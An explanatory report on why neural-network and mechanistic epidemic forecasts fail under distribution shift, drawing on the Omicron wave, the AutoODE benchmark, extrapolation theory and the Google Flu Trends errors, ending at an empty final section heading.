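# Do neural-network epidemic forecasts stay reliable when conditions change?

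## What a forecasting model learns and what can change in an epidemic

An epidemic forecast estimates how many people an infectious disease will make ill, send to hospital or kill in the coming weeks. Hospitals can use forecasts to plan beds and staff, and health agencies can use them to time warnings. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had run influenza forecasting contests for years before it began collecting forecasts of COVID-19 deaths from outside teams in April 2020. It added forecasts of cases that July. Some teams use equations that describe how an infection spreads through a population. Others use neural networks, which are flexible mathematical functions that a computer fits to past data.

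A forecasting model relies on the coming weeks resembling the past in some respect. In an epidemic, that resemblance can end quickly when a new variant spreads, immunity fades, people stay at home, or a health department changes what it counts. *Toward AI foundation models for epidemics* (Lau, Metcalf and colleagues, 2026) says epidemics are arguably harder to forecast than the weather, because biology, behaviour and policy affect one another, often quickly.

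### The forecasting task

Liu, Liu and Liu (2023), in *Machine Learning for Infectious Disease Risk Prediction*, write the task as y = f(x), where x is the inputs, y is the outcome and f is the function that maps one to the other. For hospital admissions in one US state, x might contain the admission counts from the last ten weeks, the humidity and a measure of how much people travel, and y might be the admissions two weeks from now. Forecasters call the time between the forecast and the outcome the horizon, and it usually runs from one to four weeks. Models differ considerably in their inputs. Of the 26 models that Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, seven used data on hospitalisations, seven used mobility data and twelve used demographic data.

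Builders train a network on past data, split into pairs of inputs x and the outcome y that followed. An algorithm adjusts the network's many numerical weights in small steps, each of which shrinks the gap between the network's output and the actual y. The trained network approximates P(y|x), the probability of each outcome given the inputs. Nothing in the procedure refers to viruses or immunity. If a steep rise in early December usually led to a higher count at Christmas, the network will reproduce that pattern, whatever caused it.

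Recurrent networks and transformers are both common in epidemic forecasting. A recurrent network processes the series one week at a time and carries a running summary forward. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU) are recurrent networks with learned "gates" that control how much of the old summary is kept at each step. A transformer processes the whole window at once and computes how much weight to give each week when processing every other week.

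People often call such networks black boxes. Their weights can be inspected, but, as Liu and colleagues explain, the relation between input and output is highly non-linear and exists only implicitly, spread over the structure and the fitted weights. No single weight stands for immunity or for contact between people. This matters to Lau and colleagues because the right response to a rise in cases depends on whether it comes from waning immunity, changed behaviour or a new variant, and an accurate forecast alone does not show which is the cause.

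### The SIR model and the reproduction number

Mechanistic models start from the other end, with equations for how infection spreads. The classic one divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered (R), and tracks the flow between the groups:

```
change in S per day = − β × S × I / N
change in I per day =   β × S × I / N − γ × I
change in R per day =   γ × I
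```

The parameter β is the rate of infectious contact, and γ is the rate at which infected people recover. New infections depend on the product of S and I, since each one requires a susceptible person and an infected person. An epidemic therefore grows quickly at first and later slows down as fewer susceptible people remain, even if nobody changes their behaviour.

The same equations give the reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects at a given time. In this simple model it equals (β/γ) × (S/N). The epidemic grows when it is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Suppose β/γ is 2. With nobody immune, each infected person infects two others. Once half the population has recovered, the reproduction number is 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the wave peaks. If a more contagious variant then raises β/γ to 3, the reproduction number rises to 1.5 and growth resumes, even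 though the count of infected people that day may be unchanged. A variant that evades immunity also raises the reproduction number, by moving people from R back into S.

A mechanistic model thus has a clearly defined parameter for each of these changes, but the data may not be enough to determine its value. *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting* (2026) points out that several different hidden trajectories can explain the same observed curve, and that near a peak, small errors in the parameters lead to widely different forecasts.

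### Covariate shift, concept shift and reporting change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The joint probability of inputs and outcomes is P(x, y) = P(y|x) × P(x), and either factor can change. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (Huang, Ma and Michailidis, 2026) defines the two cases for time series. Under covariate shift, the inputs change while P(y|x) stays the same. Under concept shift, which many papers call concept drift, P(y|x) changes, so the same inputs lead to different outcomes. Epidemics add a practical category, reporting change, in which changes in testing, care-seeking or case definitions alter how infections become recorded data.

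As an example for all of them, suppose a state records 100 COVID-19 hospital admissions this week and a network has to forecast next week's count.

Covariate shift occurs when the inputs change but their relation to the outcome does not. Suppose weekly admissions never exceeded 60 in the training data, but approach 100 in a new wave of a disease that behaves as before. The network has no examples near 100, so its output there depends on how the fitted curve continues beyond the data. The forecast may still be good, but deep networks have done poorly at this kind of extrapolation in simulated epidemics. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual notion of concept shift, a change in the relation itself, is ill-defined where new inputs do not overlap the old ones. No earlier data show what the relation was at 100, so a forecaster cannot establish from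 the data alone that only the inputs have changed.

In concept shift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. Suppose the training data include many weeks with about 100 admissions, followed by 110 on average. A new variant then takes over, and 100 now leads to 150. The error is hard to anticipate because the input looks familiar, and a check that compares new inputs with old ones would find nothing unusual before the outcomes arrive. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that predict students' answers, describes this as perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to because it changes P(y|x), the probability of an outcome given the input, which is what a supervised model estimates. The same reason applies to epidemic forecasting.

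Reported numbers can rise because testing has changed, even when the epidemic has not. Suppose hospitals tested only patients with symptoms last week and recorded 70 admissions. This week they test everyone admitted, so the count includes people who came in with a broken leg and also have a mild infection, and the total is 100. The jump from 70 to 100 resembles rapid growth, so the network may forecast 140 for next week, when the count will again be 100.

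A reporting change can shift the inputs, the outcome or the relation between them, so in terms of probability it is not a separate kind of change. For example, if people stop reporting their tests, admissions per recorded case rise, and a model that predicts admissions from cases faces a concept shift even though the virus is the same. The separate name is still useful because the remedy differs. Forecasters who know that the testing rule changed can correct the counts, which would not help with a more contagious variant.

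### How real events mix the three

In real epidemics, both parts usually change together, although the textbook definitions hold one fixed while the other changes. Huang and colleagues themselves describe the two shifts as often inseparable in practice. The arrival of the Omicron variant in the United States in December 2021 is a good example. In *Trends in Disease Severity and Health Care Utilization*, Iuliano, Brunkard and colleagues (2022) compared it with earlier waves. The seven-day average of reported cases reached 798,976 a day, against 250,335 at the peak of the previous winter and 164,249 under the Delta variant, so the inputs were higher than any in the data used to train models up to that point.

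The ratio of hospital admissions to cases also changed, from 78 per 1,000 cases at the Delta peak to 27 per 1,000 at the Omicron peak. A model that had learned the Delta ratio and applied it to the Omicron peak's case count would have predicted about 62,000 admissions a day, but hospitals recorded 21,586.

The way cases and admissions were recorded also affected the figures. Rader, Gertz and colleagues (2022), in *Use of At-Home COVID-19 Tests*, surveyed US adults online and found that among people with a COVID-like illness, the share who had used a home test rose from 5.7% in the Delta period to 20.1% in the Omicron period. Mandatory reporting did not cover those tests. The survey was not a random sample, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but sampling bias alone would be hard-pressed to explain a tripling. The CDC admission figures also included patients who were admitted for other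 reasons and then tested positive, and Iuliano and colleagues suspect there were more of them during Omicron. Missing cases and extra admissions both raise the ratio of admissions to cases. The ratio still fell to about a third of its earlier level, so severity per infection probably dropped more than the published figures show.

*Transmissibility, hospitalization, and intensive care admissions due to omicron* covers 609,532 detected cases in Catalonia among people aged ten or older. Hospitals admitted 3.8% of cases within 14 days in the Delta period and 0.9% in the Omicron period. Part of this drop came from a younger mix of cases rather than from the virus. People under 40 made up 39% of the Delta cases and half of the Omicron cases, and young people seldom need a hospital. By a rough calculation, if each age group had kept its Delta admission rate, the younger mix would have lowered the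 overall rate from 3.8% to about 2.8%. The rest of the fall, to 0.9%, occurred within age groups. Among people aged 60 to 79, for instance, the rate fell from 9.5% to 3.3%. Vaccination contributed to the fall within age groups, since 16.0% of the Omicron cases had had a booster dose, compared with only 1.2% of the Delta cases.

The calculation also shows that whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends on the model's inputs. For a network that receives cases by age, the younger mix is a covariate shift, which a well-fitted network could handle. For a network that receives only the total, it is a concept shift, because the same number of cases now leads to fewer admissions. Something similar applies to vaccination and past infection, which few input sets measure well. Much of what forecasters call concept shift may be covariate shift in unrecorded variables.

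People's reaction to an epidemic is itself a source of shift. *SL-BiLEM* (2026), a paper on models that include behaviour, describes a loop in which rising cases make people see more risk, so they cut their contacts and cases later fall. When a government announces restrictions, relations learned from the preceding weeks no longer hold, and the paper concludes that purely data-driven models then fail.

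People's reactions to an epidemic seem to make forecasts less reliable mainly when those reactions change. If people reacted to 100 admissions in the same way every time, their reaction would be part of P(y|x), and a network could learn it. But the reaction can change, as it does in a first lockdown or when the public has grown tired of lockdowns by the third. Mechanistic models have the same problem, because their transmission rate β then changes too. Of the 26 models in the evaluation by Lopez and colleagues, only three assumed that social distancing and similar behaviour would change during the weeks they forecast.

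### Scoring a forecast

Whether a model coped with these changes depends on what it is compared with, usually a persistence baseline, which predicts that the latest observed value will continue. The version in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected the teams' forecasts, uses last week's count as its median for each of the next four weeks and bases the spread around it on the size of its own past errors. This baseline uses no theory of epidemics, but it is still competitive because its intervals are wide.

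A modern forecast consists of a median and several prediction intervals. A 95% interval of 80 to 120 admissions means that the forecast assigns a 95% probability to the outcome falling in that range. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. Over many forecasts, the 95% intervals should contain about 95% of the outcomes, and a much lower share means that the forecasts were overconfident. But a model can achieve high coverage just by producing very wide intervals, such as zero to a million admissions.

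The interval score therefore charges for width as well as for misses. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, give it for an interval from l to u, an outcome y and a level α, which is 0.05 for a 95% interval:

```
score = (u − l)                        if y falls inside
score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (l − y)      if y falls below l
score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (y − u)      if y falls above u
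```

Lower scores are better. For the interval of 80 to 120, any outcome inside it gives a score of 40, the interval's width. An outcome of 160 lies 40 above the upper end, so the score is 40 + (2/0.05) × 40 = 1,640.

The weighted interval score (WIS) combines the intervals at all levels with the error of the median m. With K intervals, it is

```
WIS = [ ½ × |y − m| + sum of (α/2) × score over all intervals ] / (K + ½)
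```

Multiplying by α/2 brings the large penalties back to the scale of the data. In the example, it turns 1,640 into 41, which is roughly the distance by which the forecast missed plus a small penalty for the interval's width. For a forecast that gives only a single number, the WIS is the absolute error.

The WIS accounts for how far a forecast is from the outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of hospital demand, one centred on 60 with a wide spread and one centred on 80 with a narrower spread, when the outcome is 190. The wide forecast does slightly better on the logarithmic score, an older measure based only on the probability assigned to the actual outcome. The forecast centred on 80 does better on the WIS because it came closer. Bracher and colleagues consider closeness the more sensible criterion for planning beds, but acknowledge that the harsher logarithmic score may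 be better where a single misguided forecast would have very serious consequences. Under distribution shift, outcomes often fall far out in the tail of a forecast, where the choice of score can change which forecast ranks higher.

Relative WIS divides a model's WIS by that of a baseline, so a value below 1 means the model did better than the baseline. The division is necessary because WIS grows with the counts, and a 10% error adds more to the score in a large wave than in a small one. In the forecast hubs, evaluators compare each pair of models on the forecasts both made, take the geometric mean of each model's WIS ratios, and scale the result so that the baseline scores 1. This keeps a team from gaining an advantage by skipping the difficult weeks. The baseline need not be persistence. *EpiFlow* (2026), a framework for forecasts from wastewater data, uses ARIMA, a classical time-series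 model, so its relative scores are not directly comparable with those of the COVID-19 hub.

A made-up example covering 20 weeks shows what these measures can miss. Two models each forecast a median of 100 every week. One has a narrow 95% interval of 80 to 120, and the other has a wide one of 40 to 160, much like a persistence baseline. The outcome is 100 in 19 quiet weeks and 160 in the remaining week, when a new variant takes hold.

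| | WIS, quiet week | WIS, variant week | Mean WIS, 20 weeks | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow interval (80–120) | 0.7 | 47.3 | 3.0 | 95% |
| Wide interval (40–160) | 2.0 | 22.0 | 3.0 | 100% |

The narrow model's coverage exactly matches its nominal level, and its relative WIS is 1.0. In the one week when conditions changed, its score was more than twice as bad as the wide model's. With another 20 quiet weeks, it would score clearly better than the wide model, with a relative WIS of about 0.73, though it would be no better at handling a new variant. A test can show this weakness only if it scores the weeks when conditions change separately.

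## Simulated epidemics in which transmission changes

When Omicron arrived, case numbers, severity and testing all changed within a few weeks, so a bad forecast from that winter is hard to trace to one cause. In a simulation, researchers choose the equations and can change one thing at a time. Wang, Maddix and colleagues (2020) ran such simulations in *Bridging Physics-based and Data-driven modeling for Learning Dynamical Systems* to find out why neural networks had done worse than mechanistic models at forecasting COVID-19. The study dates from the first year of the pandemic, when the networks had only a few months of COVID-19 data, and later models combine networks and epidemic equations more closely.

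### The COVID-19 benchmark

*AutoODE*, the workshop version of the paper, describes how the team first compared the two kinds of model on real data. Each model forecast the cumulative numbers of infected, recovered and dead people in each US state seven days ahead, using records from 14 April to 12 September 2020. The six neural networks included a plain fully connected network, a pair of LSTMs that turns one sequence into another (Seq2Seq), a transformer, and a graph attention network, which also uses data from neighbouring states. The mechanistic models were SuEIR, an existing model that extends SIR with exposed people and unreported cases, and the team's own model, AutoODE.

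AutoODE is named after ordinary differential equations, the type of equation that the SIR model uses. For a single state, its equations are

```
change in S = − β(t) × (I + E) × S / N
change in E =   β(t) × (I + E) × S / N − σ × E
change in U =   (1 − μ) × σ × E
change in I =   μ × σ × E − γ × I
change in R =   γ × I
change in D =   r(t) × (change in R)
```

E is the number of exposed people, who are still incubating the disease. U is the number of unreported cases, I the number of reported cases and D the number of deaths. Exposed people leave the incubation stage at rate σ, and a share μ of them become reported cases. The full model adds infection between adjacent states.

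The "auto" refers to automatic differentiation, a technique also used to train neural networks. The computer solves the equations with a first guess at the parameters, calculates how a small change in each one would affect the error, and adjusts them all. Two choices help the model adapt to change. First, the transmission rate β(t) is a line that can bend at several dates, which the computer also fits, so the line can reflect events such as a school closure. Second, the fit gives more weight to recent days. Each day's weight is the square root of its number, so day 100 counts ten times as much as day 1.

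The mean absolute errors for the three test weeks were as follows, for five of the eight models:

| Model | Infected, 13–19 July | Infected, 23–29 Aug | Infected, 6–12 Sept | Deaths, 13–19 July | Deaths, 23–29 Aug | Deaths, 6–12 Sept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 8,379 | 559 | 775 | 257 | 30 | 33 |
| Seq2Seq | 5,172 | 781 | 728 | 99 | 40 | 35 |
| Graph attention network | 4,155 | 1,003 | 1,065 | 153 | 51 | 40 |
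| SuEIR | 1,746 | 639 | 888 | 136 | 39 | 47 |
| AutoODE | 818 | 514 | 600 | 109 | 41 | 39 |

Wang and colleagues report that AutoODE's error was 57.4% lower than that of the best network, but most of that difference comes from a single week. In the other two weeks, in August and September, the errors for infections, recoveries and deaths add up to 2,331 for AutoODE and 2,752 for the fully connected network, so AutoODE's total was 15% lower. The total for SuEIR, the standard mechanistic model, was 3,028, somewhat worse than that of the fully connected network, which is the simplest of the networks. A network also had the lowest error for deaths in each of the three weeks.

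In July, cases were rising steeply in most states. The fully connected network's error for infections was 15 times its August error, while AutoODE's was 1.6 times its August error. Wang and colleagues offer two explanations: the July counts lay outside the range of the training data, and there were only 90 days of training data, compared with 131 for the August forecast. The benchmark cannot separate these explanations because the week with the sharpest rise also had the shortest history. It also includes only one such week, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

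### The two shifts in the simulations

The simulations had plenty of data. In the simplest one, the networks learned to continue sine waves, which run between −1 and 1. After training, they received new waves from the same range, and then those waves moved up by 1. The shifted waves had the same shape but ran between 0 and 2, so their upper halves lay at values absent from the training data. In this report's terms, this is close to a covariate shift. The networks continued the ordinary waves well but made much larger errors on the shifted ones.

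The other shift was in the parameters of the system. Wang and colleagues simulated the Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey, the FitzHugh–Nagumo equations for the voltage of a nerve cell, and an SEIR epidemic, which adds an exposed group to the SIR model. They trained networks, including Seq2Seq, a transformer and a fully connected network, on series with parameters from one range, then had them forecast series with parameters from another. In the epidemic, the transmission rate changed. The networks' errors again rose clearly, while AutoODE, which estimated the parameters of each series afresh, was largely unaffected.

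Without a shift, the networks forecast well. In three of the comparisons within the training range, a network had a lower error than AutoODE, although the paper states that AutoODE always had the lowest.

The epidemic test lowered the transmission rate, so it resembles a lockdown more than a new variant. Because growth compounds, a rise in the growth rate causes a larger forecast error than a proportionally equal fall. Suppose a model expects cases to grow by a factor of 1.2 a week. Starting from 100, it forecasts 207 cases after four weeks. If the weekly factor instead rises by a third, to 1.6, there will be 655 cases, 448 more than forecast. If it falls by a third, to 0.8, there will be 41 cases, 166 fewer than forecast. The test therefore gives little evidence of how far a network's forecasts would fall short in a surge.

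### Why a learned forecaster fails

When growth rises to 1.6, the model has seen roughly 58, 69, 83 and 100 cases in the last four weeks, a sequence that matches its training data. None of its inputs indicate that the next step will be different.

| Weeks ahead | Forecast (growth 1.2) | Actual (growth 1.6) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 160 | 25% |
| 2 | 144 | 256 | 44% |
| 3 | 173 | 410 | 58% |
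| 4 | 207 | 655 | 68% |

The model is wrong about one number, the weekly growth, and by the same factor every week. But each week's forecast builds on the one before, so after h weeks the actual count exceeds the forecast by a factor of (1.6/1.2) to the power h, which is 1.33 after one week and 3.16 after four. Networks that forecast one step at a time and feed each output back in as the next input compound the error in just this way. A network that forecasts all four weeks at once does not avoid the problem, because it learned its four-week answer from epidemics that grew at 1.2. (A persistence baseline would do worse still, with 100 cases in every week, so a model can miss a surge badly and still beat the baseline.)

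#### The same history, different futures

No amount of training on case counts alone would have helped with the first forecast. If the training data had included many sequences like 58, 69, 83, 100, half followed by 120 and half by 160, a network trained to minimise squared error would forecast the average, 140, which matches neither outcome. A probabilistic network could give an interval that covers both. To predict which outcome will follow, a network would need an input that distinguishes between them, such as the share of a new variant among sequenced samples.

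Part of this uncertainty comes from chance. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* calculates how uncertain the final size of a small outbreak is when the reproduction number is below 1 and the forecaster knows the infection and recovery rates perfectly. The standard deviation of the final size is larger than its mean unless people recover at least 2.41 times as fast as they infect others, which corresponds to a reproduction number of about 0.41 or less. The final size depends heavily on whether an early patient happens to infect nobody or five people, which no model can predict. Chance matters less in a large epidemic because it averages out over many infections, but errors in the growth rate still multiply.

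#### No data to fix the curve outside the training range

A week later the situation has changed, because the model has now seen 160. The latest two counts are 100 and 160, and the new growth rate can be read off them. Whether a network makes use of this depends on what it has learned. Suppose all its training data grew at exactly 1.2. Then several rules fit them equally well:

| Rule | Forecast after 100, 120 | Forecast after 100, 160 |
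|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × latest count | 144 | 192 |
| latest count + 1.2 × latest increase | 144 | 232 |
| latest count × (latest count / previous count) | 144 | 256 |

The three rules give identical results on every training example, but only the last gives the right answer, 256. Because all three have the same training error, incidental details of the network's structure and training procedure determine which one it learns. If the training epidemics had grown at many different rates, only the last rule would have fit them. Variety in the training data can therefore matter more than the number of examples.

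In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied how fully connected networks with the ReLU activation, a common class, behave outside their training range. ReLU passes on positive values and sets negative ones to zero. They proved that as the input moves away from the origin in any fixed direction, the output of a wide two-layer network quickly approaches a straight line. In experiments with other depths and widths, a straight line described the output almost perfectly, often from just beyond the training data.

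Extending the early trend in a straight line predicts the later course of an epidemic poorly. Suppose a town has 1,000 people, nobody has recovered yet and β is 0.5 a day. With 100 people infected, there are 0.5 × 900 × 100 / 1,000 = 45 new infections a day, and each further infected person adds about 0.4. A network trained only on data with up to 100 infected people that continues that slope would predict 245 new infections a day when 600 people are infected. The actual number is 0.5 × 400 × 600 / 1,000 = 120, because only 400 susceptible people are left. The SIR equations give the correct number because they contain the product of S and I. The network had to infer how the curve of new infections bends from a stretch that is nearly straight.

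Xu and colleagues also showed that such networks extrapolate correctly when the true relation is linear and the training data extend in every direction from the origin. Raw case counts don't meet the second condition because they are never negative. Subtracting the mean before training helps, but counts in successive weeks also tend to rise and fall together, so many combinations of inputs never occur.

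The theorem does not cover every network. *Exactness at Inference (2026)* notes that smooth activations need separate treatment. In its example, a single unit with the GELU activation, a smooth relative of ReLU, flattens out on one side, but a whole network of these units diverged on both. Each number in an LSTM's running summary lies between −1 and 1, so the output of a standard LSTM with a linear output layer has a fixed ceiling, however large the inputs become. For all these networks, the training data do not determine how the network behaves outside the range of those data.

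#### What rescaling can repair

A simple fix would probably have improved the networks' forecasts in the sine experiment. It rescales each input window by its own mean and standard deviation, then undoes the rescaling on the forecast. A wave moved up by 1 then gives the network the same input as the original wave, and the method adds the 1 back at the end. Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, tested this on a transformer that forecast electricity use for customers and dates absent from its training data. For a forecast of 24 steps from the previous 168, the mean squared error was 23.6 when they rescaled everything by the overall training mean and standard deviation, and 0.6 when they rescaled each window separately. On traffic data, where levels differed less, rescaling each window separately made the forecasts slightly worse.

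The sequence 58, 69, 83, 100 looks the same after rescaling whether 120 or 160 comes next. Berthelier and colleagues likewise find that rescaling does not solve the problem of similar histories with different continuations. Rescaling also discards the absolute number of infections, which an epidemic forecast may need. After a rise from 50 to 100 infections, for example, susceptible people may run out sooner in a village than in a large city.

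### Was the comparison fair?

In the simulations, AutoODE had two advantages over the networks. It used the true form of the equations, which nobody knows for a real epidemic, and it refitted their parameters to each test series, while the networks kept their trained weights.

But the networks' inputs already reflected the new transmission rate, because the parameters stayed constant throughout each simulated series. Neither kind of model had to forecast across a change in transmission. As in the second week of the growth example, when the count of 160 is already available, the experiment tested whether networks with fixed weights could estimate an unfamiliar growth rate from their inputs, and these networks mostly could not.

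A mechanistic model with fixed parameters would have failed too. If its β still corresponds to a weekly growth factor of 1.2, it will forecast 207 cases after four weeks, as the network does, and it will keep assuming that growth until someone refits it. Refitting also takes time to work. It can't help in the first week, because there are no data from the faster growth yet. After one week of faster growth, a model that weights the last four weekly growth factors equally estimates a factor of 1.29 and forecasts 206 cases for the following week, when the actual number is 256.

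Having the right equations is not enough for long forecasts either. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) point out in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic* that SIR-type models can reproduce past data very well and still forecast the next stage poorly. A model can also make good short-term forecasts with the wrong parameters. When Wang and colleagues fitted AutoODE to data simulated from its own equations, it reproduced the curves of all six variables. Its estimate of the recovery rate γ was off by only about 0.001 on average, but its estimate of the transmission rate β was off by 0.46, because different combinations of β and the links between states produce the same curves. An error in β hardly matters for forecasting next week's count, but it matters to a health agency trying to determine whether transmission has changed.

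The COVID-19 benchmark is a fairer comparison because the networks, like AutoODE, were trained on data up to the week they had to forecast. They still made the large errors of July, so outdated weights cannot be the whole explanation. A network has to learn both the form of the dynamics and the current parameters from the data, and three months of one epidemic is very little data for that. AutoODE has the form built in and needs the data only for the parameters. I would attribute this part of the failure to neural networks as such, although a classical statistical model without epidemic equations shares much of it. Autoregressive models, which forecast from a weighted sum of past values, assume that the statistical properties of the series stay constant, as Liu and colleagues note. The usual remedy is to forecast the differences between successive values, which removes a trend but does not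 predict a new one.

Later work suggests that a network can learn to estimate new parameters from its inputs if its design encourages this. Wang, Walters and Yu (2021), in *Meta-Learning Dynamics Forecasting Using Task Inference*, used two networks. An encoder estimates the system's hidden properties from recent data, and a forecaster adjusts its calculations to that estimate without retraining. They tested the model on simulated turbulent flows with 25 strengths of buoyancy, some of which they held back from training. On the flows with unfamiliar buoyancy, the error was 0.65 for an ordinary network, 0.60 for the model without its encoder and 0.51 for the full model, so most of the improvement came from estimating the system's properties.

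Retraining alone helped less. The same comparison included MAML, a method that prepares a network for quick retraining. Even after the team retrained it on samples from the unfamiliar flows, its error was 0.68, no better than the ordinary network's. *Meta-learning generalizable dynamics from trajectories (2023)* describes a more successful method, which updates only a few adaptation parameters and keeps most of the network fixed. That model adjusts to an unseen system within seconds, provided the system belongs to the same family as those in training. Both studies show that a network with fixed weights isn't limited to a fixed growth rate. But they concern physical systems with constant properties and much cleaner data than case counts, so they don't show how quickly such a network would respond to a new variant.

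## Google Flu Trends: when the input data change

Case counts come from people whom a clinic or laboratory has examined. Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in November 2008, instead estimated flu levels from people's searches. The relation between searches and illness can change even when the virus does not. Within five years, the estimates had been far too low and later far too high.

Google Flu Trends was a simple statistical model, not a neural network, and it estimated current flu activity rather than forecasting it. It used Google searches to estimate the share of doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness (ILI), meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. The CDC calculates this share from the reports of a network of clinics, ILINet, and publishes it one to two weeks late, whereas search data were available within a day. The case is relevant to neural networks because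 an algorithm picked the model's inputs from millions of candidate search terms, and Google never published the list of terms it picked.

### From 50 million queries to one estimate

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, started from 50 million of the most common search queries in the United States and calculated each query's weekly share of all searches. A program using no prior knowledge of influenza then measured how closely each query's share, taken separately, followed the CDC's figures in nine regions over 128 weeks. The team ranked the queries by this measure and added up the shares of the best ones. The sum of the top 45 gave the best match on weeks held out from the fitting. The match became much worse when they added the 81st query, "oscar nominations".

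The final model had a single input Q, the combined share of the 45 queries, and estimated P, the share of doctor visits for ILI:

```
log(P / (1 − P)) = β0 + β1 × log(Q / (1 − Q))
```

The team fitted the two numbers β0 and β1 to 1,152 data points, 128 for each region. For 42 later weeks, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

Because the model used only the total, the most popular queries had the most influence, and a search by a worried healthy person counted as much as one by a patient. If β1 is 1 and the estimate is 4%, news reports that raise these searches by half would raise the estimate to 5.9%, even if nobody else had fallen ill. This would be a concept shift, since the same search volume would now go with less illness. Ginsberg and colleagues warned that panic could exaggerate the estimates in this way. They also fitted the model only to weeks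 in the flu season, because the CDC provided no figures for the rest of the year.

### Too low in 2009, too high from 2011

In spring 2009 a new influenza virus, H1N1, began to spread in the United States, and its first wave ran into the summer, a time of year missing from the training data. In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, a study by Google and the CDC, Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) compared the original model with an update that Google introduced on 24 September 2009. The update used about 160 queries instead of about 40. The errors below are root mean square errors, which give large misses extra weight.

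| | Before the pandemic | First wave (29 March–2 August) | Second wave (2 August–31 December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, original model | 0.906 | 0.290 | 0.916 |
| Correlation, updated model | 0.942 | 0.945 | 0.985 |
| Error in percentage points, original model | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Error in percentage points, updated model | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The updated model's training data ran to 13 September 2009 and included the first wave, so its accuracy on that wave does not show that it could have detected the pandemic. The second wave is a better test because most of it came after that date. In that wave, the updated model's error was less than a third of the original model's. Over the whole pandemic period, the original model's estimates were 1.4 percentage points too low on average.

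Cook and colleagues nevertheless judge that the original model performed well in the second wave, where its correlation was 0.916. Correlation measures how closely two curves rise and fall together, so an estimate that is always half the true value still has a perfect correlation of 1.

The first wave shows how misleading correlation can be. Cook and colleagues left out two weeks in late April and early May because of the enormous media attention, and found a correlation of 0.29. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) kept those weeks and used a slightly different period, and its national figures correspond to a correlation of about 0.95. Yet the model's estimate peaked at 1.5% of visits, compared with 2.7% in the CDC's data, and the model registered only 3% of the ILI activity above the normal level for the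 time of year.

The updated model later erred in the other direction. *The Parable of Google Flu*, by Lazer and three co-authors (2014), found that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. They were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season and reached more than double the CDC's figure in the next. In the week of 13 January 2013, the model's estimate was 10.56% of visits, compared with the CDC's 4.52%, according to *Google Disease Trends*, Google's own account of the failure, by Copeland, Romano and colleagues. In Lazer's evaluation, the model's mean absolute error was 0.486 percentage points, compared with 0.311 for a simple model that used only the CDC's older figures and the time of year.

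### The proposed causes

Lazer and colleagues attribute the 2009 failure to the choice of queries, which they say made the first version "part flu detector, part winter detector". If only one query in a million matched the flu curve by chance, 50 million candidates would still yield 50 such matches, more than the model used. Requiring a match in nine regions makes chance matches rarer but does not exclude queries about things that happen nationwide every winter, such as "high school basketball", which was among the top 100.

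However, the model did not include basketball, and Ginsberg and colleagues classed none of its 45 queries as unrelated to influenza. Other winter illnesses are a more likely source of the error. Cook and colleagues found that complications such as pneumonia made up 42% of the original model's search volume, related diseases such as strep throat 16% and antibiotics 12%. During the pandemic, searches for "symptoms of flu" still tracked doctor visits closely, while searches for the symptoms of bronchitis and pneumonia fell well short. This supports a weaker version of the argument, that the model depended on searches for illnesses that usually accompany winter flu.

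Even that version does not account for the whole error, because estimates based on single query categories were too low for all but one category. Cook and colleagues mention some evidence that people with mild symptoms went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic. That is a reporting change in this report's terms, and it would raise the CDC's figure without raising searches as much.

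The choice of winter queries is a poor explanation for the errors after 2011, because those estimates were too high rather than too low, and queries about flu symptoms made up 69% of the updated model's search volume. Copeland and colleagues at Google argue that heavy news coverage in the 2012–13 season led worried people to search. Google already had a filter for sudden jumps in searches, but it was designed to detect the spikes of three to seven days that news stories usually cause, and this surge lasted all season. Publicity can have this effect. When the *New York Times* printed one of the model's queries in 2008, searches for it rose immediately.

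Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, call the evidence for this explanation "tenuous". In the first week of 2012, a year before the heavy coverage, the estimate was already about 65% too high. Google had treated this as a small error because the gap was only about 1.1 percentage points when little flu was circulating. They also point out that the updated model had coped with the scares over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009. But the model's training data included the bird flu scare and the first months of the swine flu pandemic, which weakens this argument.

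Lazer and colleagues suspect that changes to Google's search engine contributed to the model's errors. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest related searches, and in February 2012 that it now showed possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Someone who looked up "flu" might then click on a suggested search for a treatment, so the same amount of illness would produce more flu-related queries. The team used Google Correlate, a public tool that found queries matching a given curve, to show that searches for flu treatments and for the difference between a cold and the flu closely followed the model's errors.

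The timing fits this explanation well, because the long run of overestimates began in August 2011. But the evidence is only a correlation. Google Correlate also returned none of the example queries that Google had published. News coverage may have added to the error in January 2013. Outsiders could not separate the two causes because Google released neither its list of queries nor its data on news coverage.

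### What refitting and recent data could repair

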